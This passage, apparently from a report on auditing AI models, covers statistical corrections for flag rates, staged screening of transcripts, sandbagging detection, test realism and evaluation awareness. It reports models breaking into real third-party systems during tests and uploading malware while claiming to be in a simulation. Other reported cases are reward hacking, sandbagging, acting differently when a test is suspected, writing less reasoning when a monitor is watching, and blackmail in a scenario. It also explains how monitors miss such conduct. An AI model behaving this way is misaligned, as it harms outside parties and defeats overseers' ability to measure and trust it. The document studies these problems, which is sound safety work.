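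An auditor needs a base rate to calculate precision in advance, but the base rate is often what the audit is meant to measure. *PreAct-Bench* assumes 8%, and at that rate no model it tested both caught at least 75% of the unethical cases and was right in at least 70% of its flags. The 8% is an estimate of the share of user requests that are malicious, which the paper uses as the closest available substitute for how often models misbehave. If models misbehave much less often than that, the precision of their flags would be lower too.

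The base rate can also vary between scenarios in the same audit. If all 21 confirmed false claims in the invented audit came from four scenarios, nearly every flag in those four would be right and all the flags in the other 196 would be wrong. The overall precision of 35% would describe neither group, so it makes sense for reviewers to sort the flags by scenario before reading them.

### Correcting the rate

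An auditor who doesn't know the base rate can estimate it from the flags with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from research on medical screening. In the invented audit, the estimate was about 1.1%. At that rate, Bayes' rule gives a precision of 34%, so about 20 of the 60 flags should be real, which is close to the 21 that the reviewers confirmed.

Such close agreement is partly luck, because the estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. A test on 500 honest reports could not rule out a true rate of 3%, and at that rate every flag in the audit could be false.

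Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that includes this uncertainty. If r is the share of n transcripts that the judge flags, and the tester used m₀ clean and m₁ real known cases, the standard error of the corrected rate is given by

SE² = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

The three terms in the square brackets come from the limited numbers of transcripts, known clean cases and known real cases. Suppose the auditor in the invented audit had tested the judge on 500 honest reports and 50 false ones. If the 2,000 runs are independent, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from zero to 2.7%, using Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples. Nearly three-quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate, and less than 1% from uncertainty about the sensitivity.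 Testing the judge on 5,000 honest reports instead of 500 would narrow the interval to 0.3% to 2.2%, if the false-positive rate stayed the same.

When known cases are expensive to label, an auditor following Lee and colleagues' approximate rule for dividing them would use about 14 honest reports for every false one here. When the behaviour is rare, adding clean examples makes the estimated rate more precise than adding examples of misbehaviour does.

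People could also skip the judge and estimate the rate by labelling a random sample of transcripts. Lee and colleagues compare this with labelling the same number of random transcripts to measure the judge's error rates. By their formula, with the error rates in the invented audit, labelling alone gives the more precise estimate whenever the true rate is below about 3%, however many transcripts the judge reads. The judge is still useful for finding individual cases, since reviewers found 21 false claims in the 60 flagged transcripts and would expect fewer than one in a random 60.

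Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, recommend a different way of combining the judge's verdicts with human labels, called prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample of the transcripts, and the estimate is

p = share flagged in the audit − (share flagged in the sample − share of real instances in the sample)

The part in brackets measures how much the judge overstates the rate. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples this estimate varies less than the Rogan–Gladen one, and that a version which adjusts the weight given to the judge's verdicts varies even less.

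Lee and colleagues object that Chen and colleagues' method becomes biased if real instances are more or less common in the labelled set than in the audit. The two groups assume different kinds of labelled data. Collections of known cases usually contain far more misbehaviour than ordinary transcripts, and the Rogan–Gladen correction can use them as long as the judge's error rates are the same in the audit. If people can label a random sample from the audit itself, this mismatch doesn't arise, and Chen and colleagues' method is the better choice.

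### When the correction fails

The correction divides by s − f, so it magnifies errors when the judge flags real instances at only a slightly higher rate than clean ones. Fiedler (2026) gives an example in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

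The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The difference s − f was about 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, so the same error rates could not be used for both. When Fiedler corrected each model with its own error rates, the interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was about three times too large. In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the method that gives the most favourable answer.

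The judge in the invented audit is much better, with s − f = 0.88, but a comparison between models could still go wrong because the behaviour is rare. If the judge's false-positive rate were one percentage point higher for a second model, and the auditor corrected both models' flag rates using the first model's false-positive rate, the second model's estimated rate of false claims would be twice its true rate.

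Correcting a result with a small set of labelled examples can leave it so uncertain that it supports almost no conclusion. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected a comparison between two ways of prompting a model, using 48 labelled examples for each. The corrected difference could have been anywhere from 14.6 percentage points in one direction to 19.7 in the other.

The formula also gives a negative rate whenever the judge flags a smaller share of transcripts than its measured false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points, and set negative results to zero. This is reasonable for an estimate, but a zero does not prove that the behaviour is absent. The false-positive rate in that study came from 3 errors in 94 cases, so the true value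 could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

If the screen flags nothing, the formula may have nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, with an automatic check that was supposed to fail bad conversations. The check failed none of the 100 conversations in one batch, but people found 23 distinct defects in them. A screen that never flags anything has a sensitivity and a false-positive rate of zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

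The language model behind the check had detected many of the problems. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the software that decided whether a conversation failed did not use the notes. It based its decisions only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. To measure an audit's sensitivity, the tester therefore has to track known cases through to the final report, not just to the judge's verdict.

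### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic faced an extreme version of the base-rate problem when it searched its records for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described the first three cases. The company had used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

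That search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR to investigate, and they contained a fourth incident. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude reviewed these in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic announced the result on September 9, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

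Screening in stages works by raising the base rate. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts. The first stage discarded 98% of the transcripts but kept all seven runs, which raised the rate to about one in 1.3 million. A simple first stage was enough because a model can hardly attack a real outside system without using the internet, and internet use usually leaves traces in the transcript.

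Even so, one in 1.3 million is very rare. If the second stage had wrongly flagged 2% of clean transcripts, as the judge in the invented audit did, it would have produced 184,000 false alarms and about six correct flags. Its false-positive rate would have to be below about one in 1.5 million for most of its flags to be right. A search on this scale therefore needs either a very selective second stage or further stages after it.

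A real instance has to pass every stage, so adding stages always risks losing some. If the stages make their mistakes independently, both kinds of rate multiply:

overall sensitivity = s₁ × s₂

overall false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

For example, suppose a second judge with the same error rates as the first rereads every flagged transcript in the invented audit. If the two judges' mistakes are independent, the pair has a sensitivity of 81% and a false-positive rate of 0.04%. At a base rate of 1%, precision rises from 31% to 95%.

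Two language models given the same rubric will probably make some of the same mistakes. If the second judge repeats half of the first judge's false alarms, the overall false-positive rate is 1% and precision is 45%. If it repeats all of them, the second stage removes no false alarms.

Judges can make the same mistake when something in the transcript misleads them all. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed this incident, because the reasoning led them to judge that nothing real was at stake. A second monitor reading the same reasoning might make the same mistake, but checking whether outside computers had installed the software would avoid it.

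Finding the four known incidents again was a useful but small test of the search. A search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 5% of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to find than unknown ones, because Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the wider search. The result makes it unlikely that the records contain many more incidents of the same kind, but it is much weaker evidence that they contain none.

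The fourth incident also shows a limit of measuring sensitivity only on the transcripts a search was given. The first search overlooked a set of transcripts, so it could not have found an incident there, however well it detected incidents in the rest. An auditor needs to check both that the collection is complete and that the judge can recognise incidents in it.

### Many categories and one model

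So far the question has been whether a single transcript contains the behaviour. When an audit puts labels on whole models, it has many more chances to make a mistake, because it usually tests for many categories at once. Suppose that a model has none of 30 unwanted behaviours, and that the audit has a 5% chance of wrongly giving it each label. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false label is

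1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

Such a model will get 1.5 false labels on average. If the mistakes tend to occur together, fewer models will get false labels, but the average will still be 1.5.

The share of labels that are wrong also depends on how many of the behaviours a model has. If it has none, every label is wrong. Suppose the audit has an 80% chance of detecting each behaviour a model has and a 5% chance of flagging each one it lacks. A model with 3 of the 30 behaviours will get 2.4 correct labels and 1.35 false ones on average, so about a third of its labels will be wrong.

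The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence for each label. With 30 possible labels, if the chance of a false label is 5% divided by 30, or about 0.17%, for each one, the chance that a clean model gets any label is at most 5%. But the audit will miss more of the behaviours that a model has.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which two statisticians published in 1995, is less strict. For each category, the auditor calculates a p-value, the chance that a clean model would produce a result at least as bad as the one observed. The auditor then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k for which

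p-value ≤ k × q / L

where L is the number of categories and q is a chosen limit, such as 10%. The categories up to that rank get the label. With 30 categories, the cut-offs are 0.33% for the smallest p-value, 0.67% for the next, 1% for the third, and so on. Under suitable conditions, this keeps the expected share of false labels among those given to q or below.

### Decoys and held-out scenarios

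Auditors face the same difficulty when they look for patterns in a model's failures. An auditor might compare long scenarios with short ones, then polite users with rude ones, then early tasks with late ones, until some difference looks large. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a procedure, JANUS, for deciding which of these patterns to report.

The auditor first fixes a list of yes-or-no properties of the test questions and splits the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, the auditor calculates how much the model's error rate differs between discovery questions with and without it. The auditor then makes decoys by shuffling the properties' yes and no labels among the questions. A decoy has no real connection to the errors, so any difference it shows is due to chance.

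At each possible threshold, the procedure estimates what share of the patterns above it are false:

estimated false share = (L / K) × D / R

Here L is the number of real properties, K is the number of decoys, and R and D are the numbers of real properties and decoys whose differences reach the threshold. Suppose 6 of 10 real properties and 8 of 200 decoys reach it. We would then expect 10 × 8/200 = 0.4 false patterns among the six, or about 7% of them. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is 10% or less. It reports a pattern only if the difference in the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

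Repantis and colleagues tested the procedure on Claude Haiku 4.5. In a controlled test, the model had to find a code by looking through linked tables, and it answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. JANUS confirmed six of ten patterns. Five of the six involved questions that needed a long chain of lookups, which the researchers had deliberately made harder. The model's error rate was 65% on those questions and 7.5% on the rest. The sixth was a lower error rate when the needed information came late in the tables. JANUS confirmed no patterns on samples from two public benchmarks, with 7 and 41 properties.

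In a separate analysis of one of these benchmarks, 20 of 34 candidate properties showed a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the discovery set. Only one of these stood out from the decoys, and its difference shrank from 36 points to 5 in the holdout set. An auditor who reported the largest difference without checking it on new questions would probably have greatly exaggerated it.

To measure false findings, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained, and repeated this 50,000 times for each dataset. The table gives the share of repetitions in which each method found at least one pattern, before and after the holdout check.

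| Dataset | JANUS, before | JANUS, after | Benjamini–Hochberg, before | Benjamini–Hochberg, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled test | 11.0% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| First benchmark | 9.9% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| Second benchmark | 23.0% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

The holdout check removed most of the false findings for both methods. JANUS did worse than Benjamini–Hochberg, which had selected the same six patterns in the controlled test. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 on the second benchmark lowered JANUS's final rate from 8.4% to 3.7%. The 8.4% comes from a separate run, so it differs slightly from the table. JANUS has no formal guarantee on its rate of false findings, so an auditor who can calculate p-values has little reason to prefer decoys.

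This protection also makes JANUS miss many real patterns. In simulations with these sample sizes, when the real difference was 5 to 15 percentage points, JANUS confirmed it less than 10% of the time. To have an 80% chance of being confirmed, a difference had to be about 36 points in two of the set-ups and 46 in the third. Repantis and colleagues therefore warn that their null results on the two benchmarks do not rule out moderate patterns.

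An audit of 30 categories could use a holdout set in a similar way, by giving a model a label only if two separate sets of scenarios both support it. If each set has an independent 5% chance of a false label in each category, the chance that a clean model gets any label falls from 79% to about 7%. In the invented audit, the auditor would have to split the 200 scenarios between the sets, rather than the ten runs of each scenario, because runs of the same scenario tend to give similar results.

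A holdout set protects against chance findings, but not against a judge that consistently mislabels innocent behaviour. If the judge labels a model's cheerful tone as deception, it will do so in the holdout set too. People still have to read some of the transcripts behind each confirmed label.

### A screen for whole models

A screen can also be designed around a chosen false-positive rate. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) built one to detect models that behave more cautiously in a test than they otherwise would, which they treat as a form of sandbagging. The screen needs only the model's answers.

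Item response theory comes from the study of human exams. It uses the same S-shaped curve as the usual model of a capability, but here θ is an AI model's general tendency to answer safely, and b is how difficult a particular item is to answer safely. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated these values from up to 192 language models' answers to eight safety benchmarks.

A student who fails the easy questions on an exam and passes the hard ones may have cheated, even if the total score looks ordinary. The screen checks for the same kind of pattern. It calculates how probable the model's set of answers is, given the model's estimated θ, and compares this with the probability expected for a model with that θ. An unusually improbable set of answers produces a low score.

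The researchers set the threshold so that the screen flagged the 10% of 171 models that scored lowest on 196 harmful requests. This fixes the false-positive rate at 10% if those models were behaving normally and new models resemble them. They call the 10% a policy choice about how many honest models an auditor is willing to re-examine unnecessarily.

To create known cases, the researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the models were more cautious only about the kind of harm they normally handled worst, the screen flagged 90% of the runs. When they were more cautious only in response to a trigger phrase, it flagged 97%. But when they were more cautious on every item, it flagged only 35%, because a model that is uniformly cautious in a test looks much like one that is always cautious.

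A second test catches many of these cases by comparing the model's θ on 40 items with an earlier estimate. It flagged 84% of the uniformly cautious runs, and the two tests together flagged between 94% and 97% of runs of each kind. The second test only works if the auditor has an earlier estimate from when the model was behaving normally. The combined false-positive rate will also usually be higher than 10%, because a model is flagged if it fails either test.

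For models, as for transcripts, the chance that a flag is correct depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. If one model in ten were sandbagging, half of the flagged models would be sandbagging, but if one in a hundred were, only about 8% would be. Nobody knows which base rate is closer to the truth. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested only models that had been told to be cautious, and they warn that a scheming model that varied its answers more cleverly might be harder to catch.

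## Whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use

Reviewers of the invented audit confirmed false claims of success in 21 of 2,000 runs, or about 1%. A firm that plans to give the same model its own work can expect a similar rate only if its use of the model resembles the audit in several respects.

### What has to stay the same

The firm's tasks must resemble the scenarios in both kind and length, since longer tasks give an agent more chances to misreport something. OpenAI advises evaluators to match the mix and length of real tasks. After incidents with a new long-running model, it paused internal use and turned the failures it had observed into tests. It found that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Test results can therefore predict behaviour in use, at least when the tester has copied the situations from the setting where the model is used.

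The firm must also use the same version of the model. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a company's employees. It has a stake in the argument because it is moving into that role, but the point about timing holds regardless.

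The software around the model can also make its behaviour in use differ from its behaviour in a test. If the auditor's scaffold lets the model run a program's tests and the firm's doesn't, the model will have fewer ways to check its work in use before reporting on it. Safeguards can skew the result in either direction. An audit with a content filter switched off will overstate how much bad output reaches users. If the filter is on, the audit will provide little evidence about the output seen by staff who use the model without it.

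Finally, the model must not behave differently because it suspects a test. An auditor can compare versions, scaffolds and filters by reading configuration files, but needs experiments to find out whether the model's suspicion changes its behaviour.

### Asking a model what it would do

The easiest way to test a model is to describe a situation and ask what it would do. One item in TrustLLM, a widely cited collection of such tests, gives the model the role of a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained.

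Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's questionnaire answers are poor evidence of how it will behave in use. Predicting behaviour from those answers requires two assumptions. The first, scaffold-generalisation, is that a model's answers about described situations match what it would do in real ones when a scaffold lets it act. The second, situation-generalisation, is that its behaviour is similar enough across the relevant real situations. They concentrate on scaffold-generalisation, which they think researchers have neglected. Situation-generalisation is a problem for most tests, including the invented audit, where the model carries out tasks instead of answering questions about them.

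They illustrate the difference with a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire, the model is told that it works inside an AI company, that an email says its weights will be retired tomorrow, and that it could secretly copy itself. It is then asked whether it will. An agent in the same position would receive office chat about lunch, a fire safety policy, and a cheerful email saying that everyone will move to a new version tomorrow. It would have to work out that the email concerned its own replacement and that it could do something about it, then act through a long series of small commands, responding to the result of each. The scaffold would also shape its reasoning by prompting it to plan and supplying stored memories.

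The evidence that behaviour in a test fails to predict behaviour in use is of mixed strength. Models often change their answers when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. If a model gives two different answers about the same situation, at least one is a wrong prediction of what it would do. Scaffolds can also greatly change what a model achieves. A simple one raised the success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%, but that result measures capability and doesn't show that the model's values or habits changed.

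The most relevant studies compare chat models with agents built from them. Models that usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out as agents, even without a prompt designed to bypass their safeguards. In another study, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

These studies show that a model's answers can differ from its actions. A questionnaire could still be useful for ranking models, just as a thermometer that reads five degrees too low still shows which room is warmer. To find out, researchers would have to give many models both a questionnaire and realistic work as agents, then see how closely the results agree. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their evidence is preliminary and that the question remains open. Still, it seems reasonable to ask people who want to use a questionnaire score as a measure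 of safety for evidence from such a comparison.

A more recent case fits their argument well. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and asked the model about it. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

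Testing agents instead of chat models only partly solves the problem. Customers can put a released model into many different scaffolds, most of which the developer does not build or control. An auditor can test only a few of them, and a good result in one scaffold is weak evidence about a very different one.

### Making a test look real

Petri avoids some of these problems because its target model acts through tools. But the auditor model normally makes up the tools, the files and the results, and a capable target may notice. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how easy the difference is to spot. In this study, which came out of an Anthropic research programme in March 2026, a judge sees an audit transcript beside a transcript of real use and has to say which is the test. The judge repeats this with every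 real transcript in a comparison set. Then

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge mistakes the audit for real use / all pairs

A judge that always spots the audit gives a win rate of 0%, and one that can only guess gives about 50%.

Kissane and colleagues compared transcripts in pairs because Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked to rate one at a time, sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. They could also have counted how often the target model mentions a test, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

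They then gave the auditor model a library of real system messages, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. In each of five scenarios, the target model had to fix a bug, but one test was impossible to pass and the user had told it not to change the tests. The auditor model ran each scenario ten times. The average realism win rate rose from 4.6% without the library to 32.8% with it, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

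This null result is evidence against one simple explanation of the original findings, that Sonnet 4.5 cheated, or refrained from cheating, mainly because the files looked fake. If so, replacing them with real files should have made a large difference.

A smaller effect could easily have gone undetected. With 50 audits in each group, a true change of 20 percentage points would reach statistical significance only about half the time if roughly half the audits contained reward hacking. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Slater and colleagues found that extra material raised the reward-hacking score in one pairing of auditor and target and lowered it in another.

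The result also doesn't show what would happen in a test that looked entirely real. At a win rate of 32.8%, the judge still picked out the audit in about two-thirds of pairs. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is, for example, 99% confident about whether it is in a test. If so, moving it from certainty to strong suspicion could have a large effect or none, depending on its threshold. They call the experiment preliminary and say that other models and tasks might give very different results. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, reward hacking increased slightly in the more realistic audits, but the uncertainty was large.

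Some scenarios look like tests even when they include realistic material. Kissane and colleagues tested a scenario in which the target model learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. Even with the library of real material, the win rate was near zero. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and plausible raised the win rate to 15.0%, and then adding the real material raised it to only 19.3%.

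Real events can seem just as implausible. When the judge compared pairs of real transcripts, it tended to label harmful conversations as tests and ordinary coding sessions as real. The win rate therefore depends on which real transcripts are used for comparison. One of the two comparison sets was 25 coding sessions from a single researcher's work, and a judge could often identify the test by picking the transcript with more at stake. To find out whether a blackmail scenario looks real, an auditor would need to compare it with real conversations that are about as strange, and those are hard to find.

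### How often models suspect a test

The realism win rate measures whether a judge can tell a test transcript from one of real use when it sees both. The target model sees only its own situation, so researchers also look for signs that it suspects a test.

The newest models show many such signs. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, says that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. According to a Chinese press report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts.

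The 96% is the share of runs in which the model considered whether it was being tested. The share in which it believed so may be much lower, because a careful agent might raise the possibility, dismiss it and carry on.

Anthropic published a lower figure for the same model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. An investigator examined the model's internal activity with interpretability tools, and a judge rated the findings. A score of 6 or more was supposed to mean that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Anthropic's figure does not conflict with AISI's, because Anthropic used a stricter standard and different scenarios.

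Williams and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters by applying three measures to GPT-5.2. For the first, a separate copy of the model read a whole transcript and classified it as real use or a test. For the second, a monitor checked whether the target model explicitly stated in its reasoning that its alignment was being evaluated. The third measure was of metagaming, which means reasoning about how others will oversee or assess the work.

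| Transcripts | Classified as a test | Stated awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

On the tests for reward hacking, GPT-5.2's awareness rate could be reported as 1.2%, 76% or 100%, depending on how it is measured. The low figure would be a poor basis for reassurance, because the model could recognise every transcript as a test when asked.

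Tests were often easy to recognise. The copy of GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved people informally trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

These rates also show how misleading a test could be in the worst case. If a model behaved well whenever it would classify the transcript as a test, and badly otherwise, it would pass nearly all of the tests in the table and behave badly in about 95% of real conversations. This assumes the model can judge its situation as well in the middle of a task as when reading the finished transcript. Nothing in these results suggests that GPT-5.2 follows such a policy.

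### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

A model can suspect a test and do exactly what it would have done anyway. Let a be the share of audit runs in which it suspects a test and b the share in real use. Let r₁ be its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects a test and r₀ its rate when it doesn't. If everything else is the same,

rate in use − rate in audit = (a − b)(r₀ − r₁)

The audit gives the right rate if the model is equally suspicious of being tested in the audit and in use, or if suspicion doesn't change its behaviour, so high awareness of testing doesn't by itself invalidate a result.

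Suppose that the model in the invented audit suspected a test in half of the 2,000 runs, and that 5 of the 21 false claims came from those runs and 16 from the others. Its rate of false claims would be 0.5% when it suspected a test and 1.6% when it didn't. If it never suspected a test in real use, the firm should expect a rate of 1.6% rather than the overall 1.05%.

If the model had suspected a test in 96% of runs, only 80 runs would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. Even if none of those 80 contained a false claim, the rate of false claims when the model doesn't suspect a test could still be as high as about 3.7%, more than three times the rate in the whole audit.

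Even a large difference between the two groups of runs would not prove that suspicion caused it. Models are more suspicious of strange or high-stakes situations, and those situations may affect their behaviour in other ways. To separate these effects, researchers have to change the model's suspicion while keeping the task the same.

The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers suppressed features that had become more prominent during alignment training, including some associated with fake or suspicious content. In some cases, the model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, which suggests that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test. However, features that represent suspicious content may also help the model in other ways, such as noticing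 a scam, so some of the extra misbehaviour could have come from losing that ability.

According to Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other*, OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that a model's reasoning about being evaluated reduced its covert actions. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026) says that models' awareness of being evaluated had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

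Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial. This complicates the view, encouraged by the findings above, that audits make models look too safe because models behave better when they suspect a test. According to Gravity7, Gemini's behaviour depended on the purpose it attributed to the scenario, and it acted unethically more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking contest. In one case, it reasoned that blackmailing an employee was the solution to the puzzle.

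OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. The gap was again in the unexpected direction, with all six models making the right decision less often in the tests than in real use. Some gaps were substantial, and the largest were in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

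A pattern across six models could have many causes, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the correct objective of the test and telling it an incorrect one both shifted the rate substantially, in opposite directions.

The agents may have produced a null result because they already suspected a test, so confirming it would add little. The result of the experiment with objectives is harder to dismiss. It suggests that auditors should record what a model thinks a test is for, as well as whether it suspects one. If a model thinks that a scenario measures persistence, it may push past a restriction that it would respect in real use. An audit could then overstate the risk for that model and understate it for another that guesses the real purpose.

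A model's suspicion that it is being watched can also change what a judge sees. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, and judges rely on written reasoning to detect some kinds of misbehaviour.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to keep treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model wrote that it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 often decided for invalid reasons that its human targets were simulated, and a model that reasons this way could do the same in real use. Such a run is better evidence that the model will accept a poor justification for bad behaviour than it is of how often the model will do harm.

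Developers have started to address these problems in public, though not always with numbers. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) list as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) considers evaluation awareness together with external validity, or whether a result holds outside the test. It also discusses the limits of the monitoring, simulated deployment and adversarial audits that OpenAI uses. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is beginning to track the gap between tests and real use directly. cheema complains that Anthropic's account of Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Both are needed to correct the rate an audit reports. A reader who knows only that 43% of transcripts were affected can't tell whether the model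 is safer or more dangerous than it looked.

### Testing on real conversations

An auditor can start from real conversations instead of making artificial scenarios more convincing. In OpenAI's simulated deployment, a new model writes the next reply in conversations that people had with an older one. This removes the usual clues that a conversation is a test well enough that, as the table above shows, GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real ones.

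That comparison used the easiest case, since GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from its own traffic. In a forecast for a new model, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new one might detect a change of style. Even with similar rates, a judge shown the two kinds of transcript side by side might be able to tell them apart.

Real conversations help with the mix of situations too. To find the source of their forecasting errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own traffic. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the scaffold, the software around the model. Scaffold differences explained most of the largest errors, including the one for the calculator trick. If the simulated environment had matched the live one exactly, no error would have exceeded a factor of about 2.5. For these models,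 differences in the scaffold caused more error than changes in what users were asking.

Agents make the environment much harder to reproduce. A coding agent may call hundreds of tools that read or change files, and by the time of the test those files have usually changed. Testing an unreleased model on live systems would reproduce the environment exactly, but it could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

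OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools. It tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used its coding agent. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only versions of network services. A judge saw a real ending and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra material, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is about what guessing would give.

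This is much closer to parity than the 32.8% that Kissane and colleagues achieved, but the judge had a harder task, because the two versions differed only in the final turn. The researchers had also improved the simulator over eight rounds against successive versions of the same judge, so a different judge might find flaws that this one missed. And they had the complete code for the sessions they used, which an auditor won't have for most real work.

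OpenAI says that the method needs infrastructure to be built first but can then reuse conversations and graders, while ordinary tests need more manual work for each new set of prompts. The main obstacle for outsiders is access, because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the most informative evidence often depends on private conversations that only the developer holds. An outside auditor may therefore have to trust the company's sample, including its decisions about which users and products to leave out.

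A public collection of conversations can partly fill the gap. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat for each of three models. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. This is a respectable result, given that the conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and were with much older models. But outside auditors also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned actions was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, though this difference could be due to chance. Nobody has shown that WildChat works as well for models from other companies, or that a similar collection would work for agents.

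Past conversations also leave out the new situations people will put a model in when it gains a new tool or becomes good enough for a new kind of job. Even if use stays the same, a sample of conversations will probably miss very rare disasters, so auditors still need tests that look for severe failures directly. However, a model is more likely to recognise those as tests.

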